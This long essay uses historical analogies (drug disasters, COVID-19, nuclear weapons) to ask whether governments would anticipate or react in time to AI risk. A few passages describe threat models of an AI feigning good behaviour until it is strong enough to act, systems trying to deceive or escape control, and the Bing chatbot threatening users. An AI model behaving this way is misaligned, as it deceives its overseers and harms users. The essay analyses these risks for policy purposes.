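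MIRI rejected climate change as a comparison mainly because it expected the damage, especially to policy-makers, to be very small next to the damage from AI. Most of the harm from climate change will fall on disadvantaged people in poor countries. Magnetic storms from the sun were too small a risk, since even the highest estimate, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years. The eradication of smallpox in 1979 required worldwide cooperation, but people had known the disease for millennia, and countries without it could save money on vaccination. Sinick looked only briefly at cyberwarfare, CFCs and the Cuban missile crisis, and MIRI thought they needed more study before it could offer even initial thoughts.

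MIRI warns that the investigation covered only a few cases, some of them very shallowly, and can't support confident conclusions. The fifth criterion also needs more care than the study gives it. An AI catastrophe would kill policy-makers along with everyone else, but that gives them a reason to act only if they believe it could happen. Sinick says that people who think the risk is small may leave it to others. A politician who doubts the danger has about as little personal reason to act as one who expects climate change to harm mainly poor people abroad. On incentives, at least, climate policy may be a better guide to AI policy than MIRI allowed, even if the expected damage from climate change is much smaller.

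### Whether reaction would be enough for AI

AI meets some of the conditions that made it enough to react after the disaster in 1937, but not reliably. People notice harm that interrupts their daily lives. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates this with two cyberattacks from before capable AI agents existed. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying across the southeastern United States. A 2015 attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but made little lasting impression outside the security community. An AI that is feigning good behaviour may do no visible harm until it is ready to act.

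It can also be hard to establish that AI was responsible. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how quickly they changed their code was a clear sign that they were using AI. But a germ designed with AI might carry no sign of it, and scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 or even the 1918 flu came from. Holly Elmore's *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on.

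The main disagreement is about whether failures will be limited and repeatable. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity may not survive the first critical failure. An AI has a reason to behave well while it is too weak to defeat humanity, but it may lose that reason once it is strong enough. Developers would have to trust safety methods they had tested only on weaker systems. If those methods failed, nobody would be left to investigate and try again, so even excellent reactive competence would be useless.

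Others expect the danger to arrive gradually, with clumsy systems trying and failing to deceive people or escape control long before any system could succeed. Christiano similarly forecasts that developers will face a slightly easier control problem before each hard one. One reader of Elmore's post compared AI failures to plane crashes, which make flying safer because investigators learn details from each crash that nobody could have worked out beforehand.

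Both views can be right about different risks. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks that societies survive, so defenders can learn from one attack before they face the next. Loss of control is harder to learn about this way. If the same flaw in training causes both small and large failures, engineers can study it in a weak system. But if a system misbehaves only once it is strong enough to succeed, weaker systems won't show the problem.

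The last condition is enough time to respond. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, whereas AI companies release more capable systems every few months. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that humanity could pass a point of no return without noticing, while everyone was still alive and perhaps quite happy. A disaster after that point would come too late to help.

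### No fire alarm

Acting early would be easier if everyone agreed on a sign that AGI was close. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) predicts that no such sign will come. It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Each person sees that the others look calm and doesn't want to seem foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it makes leaving socially safe because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

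Yudkowsky thought that signs of AGI would always be ambiguous, because experts could explain away each new advance. People can be wrong even about inventions they will soon make themselves. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky also expected that any general panic about AI would start by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and would focus on relatively trivial dangers.

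This second prediction did badly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A real advance in AI, not a film, set off the public alarm, which included the danger that worries Yudkowsky most. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Worrying about AI in public became much more respectable, and governments began to hold summits and draft laws.

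Yudkowsky's main claim has held up better. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has now passed tests once proposed as signs of AGI, such as winning at Go or holding a convincing conversation, without producing wide agreement that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky had treated permission to worry and agreement as parts of the same thing, but after ChatGPT's release many people felt free to worry without agreeing on how much time was left or what to do.

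### What makes a warning shot useful

A fire alarm would show that AGI was near even if nothing had gone wrong, whereas a warning shot is a limited disaster or near-disaster. Elmore calls ChatGPT a warning shot that worked on her, since it led her to leave her job and start the campaign group PauseAI US, but by these definitions it was closer to a fire alarm for one person.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists what an effective warning shot would need. It must happen early enough, be sudden and shocking, and surprise people who had thought the risk was small. They must blame AI for it, turn against further AI development, and have a workable policy ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking, but people might not blame AI, and governments might well fund more AI to develop vaccines. Military successes are even less likely to lead to restraint. The US military's Maven system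 has made targeting many times faster, and generals who see this will probably want more AI.

Near misses are especially easy to misread. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users. Some people were alarmed and others were amused, and Microsoft patched the behaviour. The essayist Gwern concluded that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who are already worried will see a narrow escape in an event that sceptics consider harmless.

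A warning can also cause too much alarm, or alarm about the wrong thing. *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which changed how Americans saw nuclear power. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, no deaths are projected from the accident, while pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. If fear of reactors kept coal plants running, the warning probably led to more deaths.

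Yudkowsky doubts that a clearer warning would help much. His "law of continued failure" holds that a civilization foolish enough to make an obvious mistake won't become sensible after the next disaster. Suppose each warning has an independent 20% chance of producing a good response. Five warnings then give a 67% chance of at least one. But if there is a 20% chance that our civilization would respond well to every warning and an 80% chance that it would ignore them all, the chance of a good response is 20% however many warnings it gets.

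The drug disasters suggest that both views are partly right. Congress had neglected drug safety for years, but it acted within months of the deaths in 1937 and again after thalidomide. Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen when a system already does most things right and fails at only one or two steps. In both cases, the United States already had a working drug agency, a written bill and a determined person pressing for it, and mainly lacked enough support in Congress. Elmore thinks AI campaigners should likewise prepare the public before a disaster, and should do the same work whether or not they expect one. One commenter agreed with much of this, but thought that campaigners who expect brief opportunities might sometimes need to act differently.

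## The COVID-19 response as evidence

COVID-19 is the example pessimists about AI cite most often. Experts had warned of such a pandemic for decades. It killed at least 7 million people by official counts, and perhaps 25 million in all, so governments had good reason to prevent another. Their record is evidence of how well they anticipate disasters and how well they react to them.

### A rehearsal for AI

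Early in the pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, advanced AI arrives gradually. By Christiano's definition, which Krakovna uses, the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even that would be very fast, since it means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so.

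A slow takeoff seems safer because people could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that institutions had all three opportunities during the pandemic and that most wasted them.

- *Learning from experience.* Governments had dealt with SARS, a related virus, but they didn't adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Advanced AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that defeat the methods people learned on them.
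- *Warning signs.* Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China. Most of them didn't use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing, though both were cheap and the danger was well understood.
- *Consensus.* As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to act early risked looking hysterical, and Krakovna expects the same of AI.

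She concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

Early in 2021, Soares told people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. He saw the pandemic as a practice run for AI, and by October 2022 he thought the practice run had failed. Governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, even though a pandemic had just cost trillions of dollars and, as far as he could tell, the research had little support beyond a few researchers who found it interesting. He argued that if governments can't coordinate on this after such a warning, they won't coordinate on AI, which is harder because companies stand to make enormous profits and the case that it could be catastrophic is more abstract.

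This argument assumes that the first problem was easier, and that failing at it is strong evidence about the second. Kokotajlo replied that a government can be good at the harder of two tasks, which weakens the second assumption. Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that failing at things that seem easy must still count as evidence. Mau agreed, but thought the evidence was much too weak to show that policy probably can't deliver what AI safety needs.

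### Tests, masks and advice about masks

Three failures of the American government are central to the pessimists' case, and all three happened.

The first failure was in testing, when a contaminated ingredient delayed the test made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in February 2020. According to *America's COVID-Testing Debacle*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, manufacturers and hospital and research laboratories were ready to fill the gap, but the actions of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reportedly held them back. Once the government had declared an emergency, laboratories needed the FDA's permission to use tests they had developed themselves. The FDA relaxed this rule on 29 February, more than three weeks after the declaration. The delay is hard to excuse, because officials had let laboratories use their own tests to make up for slow official ones during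 the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the Zika outbreak, according to *CDC Whistleblower Identified the Fatal Flaw in Testing Years Ago*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a group that monitors the federal government.

Protective equipment was also in short supply. *On AI Doom* notes that the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks in its stockpile and was estimated to need 3.5 billion. That estimate covered a full year of a severe pandemic, and nobody planned to store that many. But the government had handed out about 85 million N95 masks in 2009 and never replaced most of them.

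Officials also gave bad advice about masks. At the end of February the Surgeon General told Americans to stop buying them, saying they didn't protect the public, but on 3 April the CDC advised people to wear cloth ones. New evidence that people without symptoms could infect others explains part of the reversal. Officials had also wanted to save the remaining masks for hospital staff, so the bad advice was partly a result of the empty stockpile.

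The shortage of masks led to poor advice about masks, and the shortage of tests hid how far the virus had spread, which made later decisions harder. Because these failures were connected, they are weaker evidence of general incompetence than three unrelated ones would be.

### How closely a pandemic resembles AI

Commenters on Krakovna's post disputed the comparison. One expected institutions to have much more time with AI. Governments took about two months to react to COVID-19, which is too slow for a virus but would be quick if AI gave years of warning. The same commenter argued that the pandemic had posed many new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the causes of misalignment would probably be much the same in weak systems as in powerful ones. Others replied that governments had failed at familiar problems too, and the commenter conceded that the newness of the problems didn't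 fully account for the failure.

Another difference is that developers choose whether to release an AI system, while nobody can stop every new virus from emerging. This makes an AI disaster easier to prevent in principle, but the owners of AI systems profit from releasing them, whereas no company was trying to spread the virus.

Someone else thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas people would notice AI gradually changing the economy. This underrates the warnings governments had from SARS, swine flu and Ebola, which had all broken out in the previous two decades.

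In a comment on Soares's post, Fabian Schimpf questioned whether governments had received the relevant warning. Their official view was that the virus came from animals, which gave them little new reason to ban risky laboratory work. Bensinger replied that governments were also neglecting faster vaccine development, which would protect people from natural viruses too. His reply is persuasive because it holds wherever the virus came from.

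### Vaccines and emergency money

The pessimists say less about vaccines, the greatest success of the pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December Britain and the United States had authorized a vaccine that was about 95% effective at preventing illness in its trial. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to reach the public. The American government paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year.

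Funding came even faster. The United States enacted a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion on 27 March 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic.

In December, the FDA authorized the vaccines through the same emergency procedure that had kept laboratories from using their own tests in February. The agency had the same legal powers throughout, yet it was both an obstacle and a great help within a year, which is difficult to explain by its general level of competence. By December, it had had months to plan, and the whole government was pressing for a vaccine.

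Some of this success came from learning from experience, since the vaccines depended on earlier research into related viruses. Krakovna later saw signs of improvement during the pandemic too. Britain was slow to lock down against the Alpha variant, partly because politicians didn't want to cancel Christmas, but she thought governments generally reacted faster to the later Omicron variant. This gave her some hope that small AI disasters could teach institutions to handle larger ones, at least if the two were similar.

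Most of the vaccine effort was still a reaction to the pandemic. About 300,000 Americans had died by the time the US began vaccinating people outside trials. Vaccines and relief payments also gave people something they wanted, whereas restraint in AI would take something away from powerful companies.

Lockdowns are a better precedent for halting AI development. In the spring of 2020, governments told about half the world's population to stay at home and closed businesses whose owners badly wanted to stay open. They accepted enormous economic and social disruption once they believed the danger was immediate. But they expected the closures to be temporary, and people were already dying. Neither would be true of a long halt that began before any disaster.

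### Countries that did better

Results varied widely between countries. By mid-2022 the United States had recorded about 3,000 deaths from COVID-19 per million people and Australia about 360. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated that more than 4 in every 1,000 people in Bulgaria had died of the disease by September 2021, at least twice the rate in neighbouring Turkey. It also found that Iceland and Singapore had largely prevented both infection and death, even after adjusting for differences such as age and climate.

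If a failing of civilization as a whole had caused the bad responses, every country should have responded badly. The variation between countries suggests that ordinary governments could have responded well, and that the causes of failure were more local. Deaths aren't the only measure of a response. Australians also lived with closed borders, and some people think the harms of their government's restrictions outweighed the benefits. That objection is about how to weigh harms and benefits, and it doesn't change the difference in deaths.

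A pessimist can reply that only a few countries are building the most advanced AI. A sensible policy in Iceland would do little to stop a reckless company in California. Australia could protect itself from other countries' mistakes by closing its borders, at least for a while, but no border would keep out a superintelligent system. Some advantages that helped in 2020, such as being an island or having lived through SARS, also have no obvious equivalent for AI.

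This reply is right about what AI safety requires, but it gives up the broader claim. The evidence then concerns how the United States and China in particular would behave. China's early record was very different from America's. Bollyky and colleagues put China's infections at about 1 per 1,000 people by September 2021. China achieved this with harsh controls, after local officials had suppressed doctors' early warnings.

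*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* draws a more moderate lesson from the pandemic. It advises forecasters to expect partial solutions and an outcome near the middle of the range, with neither a worldwide ban on AGI nor the worst case. A commenter objected that if everyone dies in most of the possible outcomes, the middle one is extinction. Experience with COVID-19, which kills fewer than 1% of the people it infects, can't settle which outcomes are possible for AI.

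### Whether capable states did better

If general competence matters as much as Soares thinks, countries with strong institutions should have had better results in the pandemic. Researchers could test this using the Global Health Security Index, which had scored countries on their preparedness in October 2019, just before the pandemic, and ranked the United States first.

The index did poorly in early tests. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that neither score was correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests had reached the same conclusion, and that in several of them the countries rated as better prepared had more deaths.

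Bollyky and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests, on 177 countries. They adjusted infection rates for factors including season, altitude, population density and income, and adjusted deaths per infection for age and general health. Then they tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society one at a time. Higher preparedness scores did not predict fewer infections or fewer deaths per infection. Neither did higher World Bank ratings of government effectiveness, a much closer measure of general competence.

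Trust in other people, trust in the government, and low corruption all predicted fewer infections. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5% of the variation between countries and trust in the government for 7.4%. If trust was the cause, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in the government would have prevented about 13%. Similarly, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower death rates in parts of the country where people trusted each other more.

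These results don't show that competence was irrelevant. Competent states tend to be rich, so adjusting for income may have removed some of their advantage. Because Bollyky and colleagues tested 28 measures, they had to set a very strict significance threshold, which a modest effect could easily miss. Together, the background factors and the two trust measures also left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

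Later studies were more favorable to the index. According to *The Global Health Security Index*, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate in the European Union and Britain was +0.52 early in the pandemic but −0.55 by July 2021, so better-prepared countries first appeared to do worse and later did better. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* offers one explanation. Countries that score 10% higher on the index detect about 15% more of their infections, after allowing for income. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 90% of its deaths and the other 30%, the first will seem to have three times as many deaths. After adjusting for this and for age, greater preparedness was associated with lower death rates.

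Poor records can't be the whole explanation, because Bollyky and colleagues also tried to correct for them and still found no benefit from preparedness. Preparedness probably saved some lives, but it didn't reliably predict which countries would do well in the first year. This counts against a strong common factor. Trust is a better candidate, though the trust that mattered here was citizens' trust in each other and in their government. Restraint in AI depends more on trust between rival companies and between rival states, and a country whose citizens trust each other may have very little of that.

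### What the practice run was testing

Another objection to Soares is that nobody who knows politics expects governments to behave rationally in every crisis, so one bad response is no reason to despair. The objector listed threats that governments had handled sensibly, or at least forcefully, including Y2K, asteroids, and the Soviet nuclear weapons that American money helped secure after the Cold War.

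Rob Bensinger answered that Soares was testing something narrower, which was whether advocates could get at least one government to do better than any has done before. In Bensinger and Soares's view, a plan that relies on government requires this, because AGI is much harder than anything governments have dealt with and matching their best past performance wouldn't be enough. COVID-19 was probably the best chance anyone would get to see whether advocates could do it. Even after a pandemic, with the public paying attention, advocates couldn't get governments to do as well as they had on Y2K. Bensinger still thought it worth trying to improve government, but preferred plans that don't fail if government does.

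This is a better argument than the one about governments being incompetent, and the list of past successes doesn't answer it. But a test of what advocates can achieve is only informative if they tried hard. Several readers asked what the "valiant effort" Soares mentions had consisted of, and nobody produced a list of campaigns. LawrenceC observed that far more people in effective altruism were working on AI policy than on biological risks, and that few of those working on biological risks were trying to prevent gain-of-function research. One attempt nearly succeeded, when President Biden's main spending bill originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness. Congress dropped the money, and one reader who had looked into it blamed a lack of grassroots support. A British reader reported the opposite of Soares's experience, saying that influencing pandemic policy had seemed easy and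 effective.

Soares took seriously the possibility that the advocates were just too junior, and that in twenty years they might be senior officials whose advice governments follow. He was sceptical, asking why anyone should expect the voices of reason to be so much louder in 2041 than in 2021. But campaigners often need six to ten years to pass a major reform, so his verdict after less than two years was early.

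### Soares's predictions, five years on

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares bet that governments wouldn't conclusively stop gain-of-function research worldwide or build and maintain the systems needed to develop and distribute vaccines quickly. He thought they would fall far short ("Not even close"), and both predictions can now be checked.

Soares's prediction about gain-of-function research has held, but less clearly than he expected. The United States paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later, and a Senate bill for a permanent ban stalled in 2021. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it at home until the government had a stricter policy. The White House missed its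 120-day deadline for writing that policy, the order doesn't ban privately funded research, and there is still no worldwide ban. But his remark that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing" no longer describes American policy, because one of the largest funders of biological research has suspended a whole category of it.

It isn't clear that the order was a product of competence. Trump's administration believes that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory, which American intelligence agencies still dispute, and it distrusts much of the scientific establishment. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggested that some apparent incompetence, such as a strong public backlash or a general suspicion of frightening technology, could be helpful for AI. The order fits this suggestion, but it doesn't pass Bensinger's test because the advocates he had in mind weren't its main cause.

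The record on vaccines is mixed. In August 2025 the same administration cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the kind that had worked so quickly in 2020. The European Union signed contracts in 2023 to reserve factory capacity for up to 325 million doses a year. Soares was right that the world as a whole wouldn't build what it needs, but "not even close" is too harsh for Europe. The American government's decisions also fit poorly with the idea of a single level of competence, because within a few months it became stricter about one biological danger and weakened its defenses against another.

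International cooperation has advanced slowly. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiation. It is meant to share vaccines more fairly and improve surveillance of new diseases, but it doesn't ban gain-of-function research. The members left the hardest question to an annex, which will set out how countries share samples of dangerous germs and what they get in return. The agreement can't open for signature until the members adopt the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States withdrew from the negotiations and, in January 2026, from the WHO itself.

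*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* (2026) examines the money. It compares what three programmes were supposed to receive with what they got.

| Programme | Planned or pledged | Received |
|---|---|---|
| HERA, the EU's health emergency authority (2022–2027) | €4.5 billion | €3.28 billion |
| American preparedness plan | $88.2 billion | about $0.77 billion |
| Pandemic Fund, for poorer countries | $3 billion | $3.1 billion |

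The essay concludes that governments made big promises and then forgot them, and it cautions against pinning hopes for AI on people reacting sensibly to a warning. One commenter pointed out that the figures don't quite support this. The Pandemic Fund got its money, HERA had received nearly three-quarters of its budget with time remaining, and Congress had never approved the American plan. Perhaps governments had never cared much about the next pandemic, even during COVID-19. Another commenter objected that spending is a poor measure of learning, because some of the most useful reforms, such as making it easier to test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, would cost very little.

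The American figure is still hard to defend. By the essay's estimates, the pandemic cost the United States about $5 trillion in lost health and $2 trillion in lost output. Even a 1% annual chance of a repeat would mean an expected loss of $70 billion a year. A programme that reduced that loss by a tenth would be worth $7 billion a year, about nine times what the plan delivered in total.

### How far one pandemic should move a forecast

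The response to COVID-19 is evidence that governments prepare badly for dangers they have been told about and lose interest soon after a crisis passes. It is weaker evidence about how they would act during an AI crisis, when they might respond very forcefully. It is weakest as evidence about technical alignment, which depends more on researchers and companies.

Invented numbers can illustrate how far the pandemic should move a forecast about AI. Suppose a response this poor had an 80% chance of happening if governments are going to mishandle AI, and a 50% chance if they aren't. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability of mishandling at 62%. If the rapid vaccines count as separate evidence, with a 40% chance in the first case and 60% in the second, the probability falls to 52%. The pandemic record is too mixed to move someone from even odds to 90% on its own, because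 it would have to be nine times as likely if governments are going to mishandle AI as if they aren't.

Bensinger calls his and Soares's conclusion "overdetermined", meaning that other evidence would be enough without the pandemic. Most of their pessimism comes from how difficult a problem they think AI is. The pandemic gives people who share that view little reason to change it, but it should make others somewhat more doubtful that governments will act before an AI disaster or keep acting for long after one.

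## The nuclear record as evidence

Governments have managed nuclear weapons for about eighty years, so the nuclear record is a longer test of institutions than the pandemic. It also meets most of MIRI's six criteria for a useful comparison with AGI, since leaders had strong personal reasons to prevent a nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although one might have on several occasions, and both optimists and pessimists cite this record.

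### What went right

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Sweden and South Korea abandoned their programmes, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them, and the main nuclear powers have promised to work towards disarmament.

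Countries have also destroyed most of the warheads they built. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world had about 70,300 in 1986 and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83%. But most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War, when the two largest powers had much less reason to compete. During the Cold War, the total kept rising until 1986, sixteen years after the treaty took effect.

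The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to some limits while they were enemies, including a 1972 treaty on missile defences, but on the whole they were much better at keeping the bomb from other countries than at limiting their own arsenals. This matters for AI because restraint would require the leading developers to hold themselves back.

### What nearly went wrong

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. On the most dangerous day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, the captain wanted to fire it, and a senior officer named Vasili Arkhipov talked him out of it.

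Jonah Sinick, who looked into the crisis briefly for MIRI, concluded that the leaders' conduct is evidence against elites handling AI well, even if the chance of all-out war was only 1%. He called this a guess, but the reasoning is sound. If a war would have killed 200 million people, a 1% chance of one amounted to 2 million expected deaths. Both governments did learn from the crisis. In 1963 they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agreed to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere.

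The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he later said he had been only about 50% sure. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

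Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and Soviet commanders would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Still, Tegmark (2015) points out in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol and passed the alarm on. He lists other close calls that began with power failures, navigation errors and faulty intelligence.

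Accidents with the weapons were another danger. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion.

Governments also misunderstood what a nuclear war would do. Scientists realized only in the 1980s that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. By one estimate that Tegmark cites, summers in the main farming regions of the United States, Europe, Russia and China would be about 20°C colder. For nearly four decades, governments had planned for wars that might have starved their own populations even if the enemy never fired back. They were slow to evaluate this risk, but they then responded sensibly. Reagan and Gorbachev both said later that the research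 had contributed to their decision to cut their arsenals.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss a reported handshake deal to respect its limits for six months while the two countries talked about a replacement. The deal included no inspections. Under the treaty, the US Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its submarines. Lewis believes the Navy could reverse this fairly easily, and without inspections Russia might not find out.

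The six months passed without a new treaty. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, quotes a Russian spokesman complaining in late September that negotiations still hadn't begun. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought, repeating a vow Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue about nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks.

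Trump wants the next treaty to include China. China has little reason to agree because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China is also expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, expects the world total to start rising again in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). The number of warheads available for use has already risen for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

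These failures haven't undone the earlier successes, since arsenals are still far smaller than in 1986. But they show that restraint can lapse when rivals stop renewing it. An AI treaty that held for fifteen years, as New START did, would be enough only if developers learned to build safe systems in that time.

### How much survival proves

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so hostile powers have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of war each year is *r*, the chance of getting through 77 years without one is (1 − *r*)⁷⁷. The table gives this for three values of *r*. The last column is for someone who began by thinking the three values equally likely and then learned that there had been no war.

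| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Probability of this risk level, given no war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 79% | 59% |
| 1% | 46% | 34% |
| 3% | 10% | 7% |

The long peace is good evidence against a yearly risk of 3%, but it barely distinguishes 0.3% from 1%. It is only 1.7 times as likely at 0.3% as at 1%, and it would take about 327 years of peace to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Even with no risk at all, the peace would be only 2.2 times as likely as with a 1% risk. This is one reason estimates still differ so much. Tegmark mentions guesses of 0.01%, 1%, and more than 1% a year.

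The risk varied from year to year, but the calculation needs only an average. If the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war and there was no risk in any of the other years, the chance of surviving the whole period would be the same as with a constant risk of about 0.5% a year.

How much 77 years without nuclear war should change someone's view of our competence depends on how much risk they think an incompetent civilization would have run. Suppose they give a 30% chance that our civilization is competent, and believe that a competent one would run a 0.3% risk of nuclear war each year. If an incompetent one would run a 1% risk, the 77 years raise the 30% to 42%. If it would run a 3% risk, the 30% rises to 78%. But 0.3% a year is a poor standard, because it means a one-in-five chance of nuclear war within a long human lifetime, in a world where hardly anyone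 wants one.

The absence of nuclear war is evidence about how dangerous the near misses were. In a 2021 podcast quoted in *nuclear war anthropics*, the host Julia Galef said she would have given many of them about a 25% chance of leading to war, but concluded that she might not be good at assigning these probabilities. Ten incidents at 25% each would leave only a 5.6% chance of peace, compared with 60% if each had a 5% chance of leading to war. So either we were very lucky, or most of the incidents were further from war than dramatic retellings suggest, perhaps because other safeguards would have worked.

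### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers doubt that survival is evidence of safety at all, because nobody would be here to notice if we hadn't survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record misleading. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and *Q* the chance that humanity would survive it. Among the histories that still contain people, the proportion that include the catastrophe is

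*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to about 9%. The catastrophe had an even chance of happening, but survivors would find it in only one history in eleven and might conclude that it was 5.5 times rarer than it really was. Ćirković and colleagues focus mainly on natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, though they count global nuclear war among the risks to human existence.

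The effect depends on how deadly the catastrophe is. If *Q* is 90%, the same calculation gives 47%, close to the true 50%. Nuclear war is probably closer to this case, because even a terrible one would likely leave some survivors, who would know about it. A war that killed nearly everyone would leave fewer people to look back on it, and some philosophers think this should affect our estimates too.

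Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed even for catastrophes that would kill everyone. He imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. If she learns that Earth has had few eruptions and none that killed everyone, she should conclude that eruptions are probably rare. A human who knows the same facts has the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion, even though no human could have observed an eruption that killed everyone.

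Thomas accepts that survivors tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate implies. But their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and the two effects cancel out. He compares this to a man who tosses a coin many times while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but today it is silent. Its silence suggests that there were few heads, but once the man has counted the heads, the silence gives him no further information about the coin. Similarly, once we have counted the nuclear wars since 1949 and found none, the fact that we are alive to count them gives us no further information about the rate of nuclear war.

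A comment on *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* makes a different objection. If we can explain the absence of nuclear war by saying that we wouldn't otherwise be here with the knowledge we have, we can explain any known fact that way. Nobody who knows that King George VI had five siblings could exist in a world where he had six, but that doesn't explain the size of his family.

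These objections are convincing, and the figures in the table above don't need adjusting. The record's real weakness is that 77 years is too short to distinguish a small risk from a moderate one.

### Safe organizations or lucky ones

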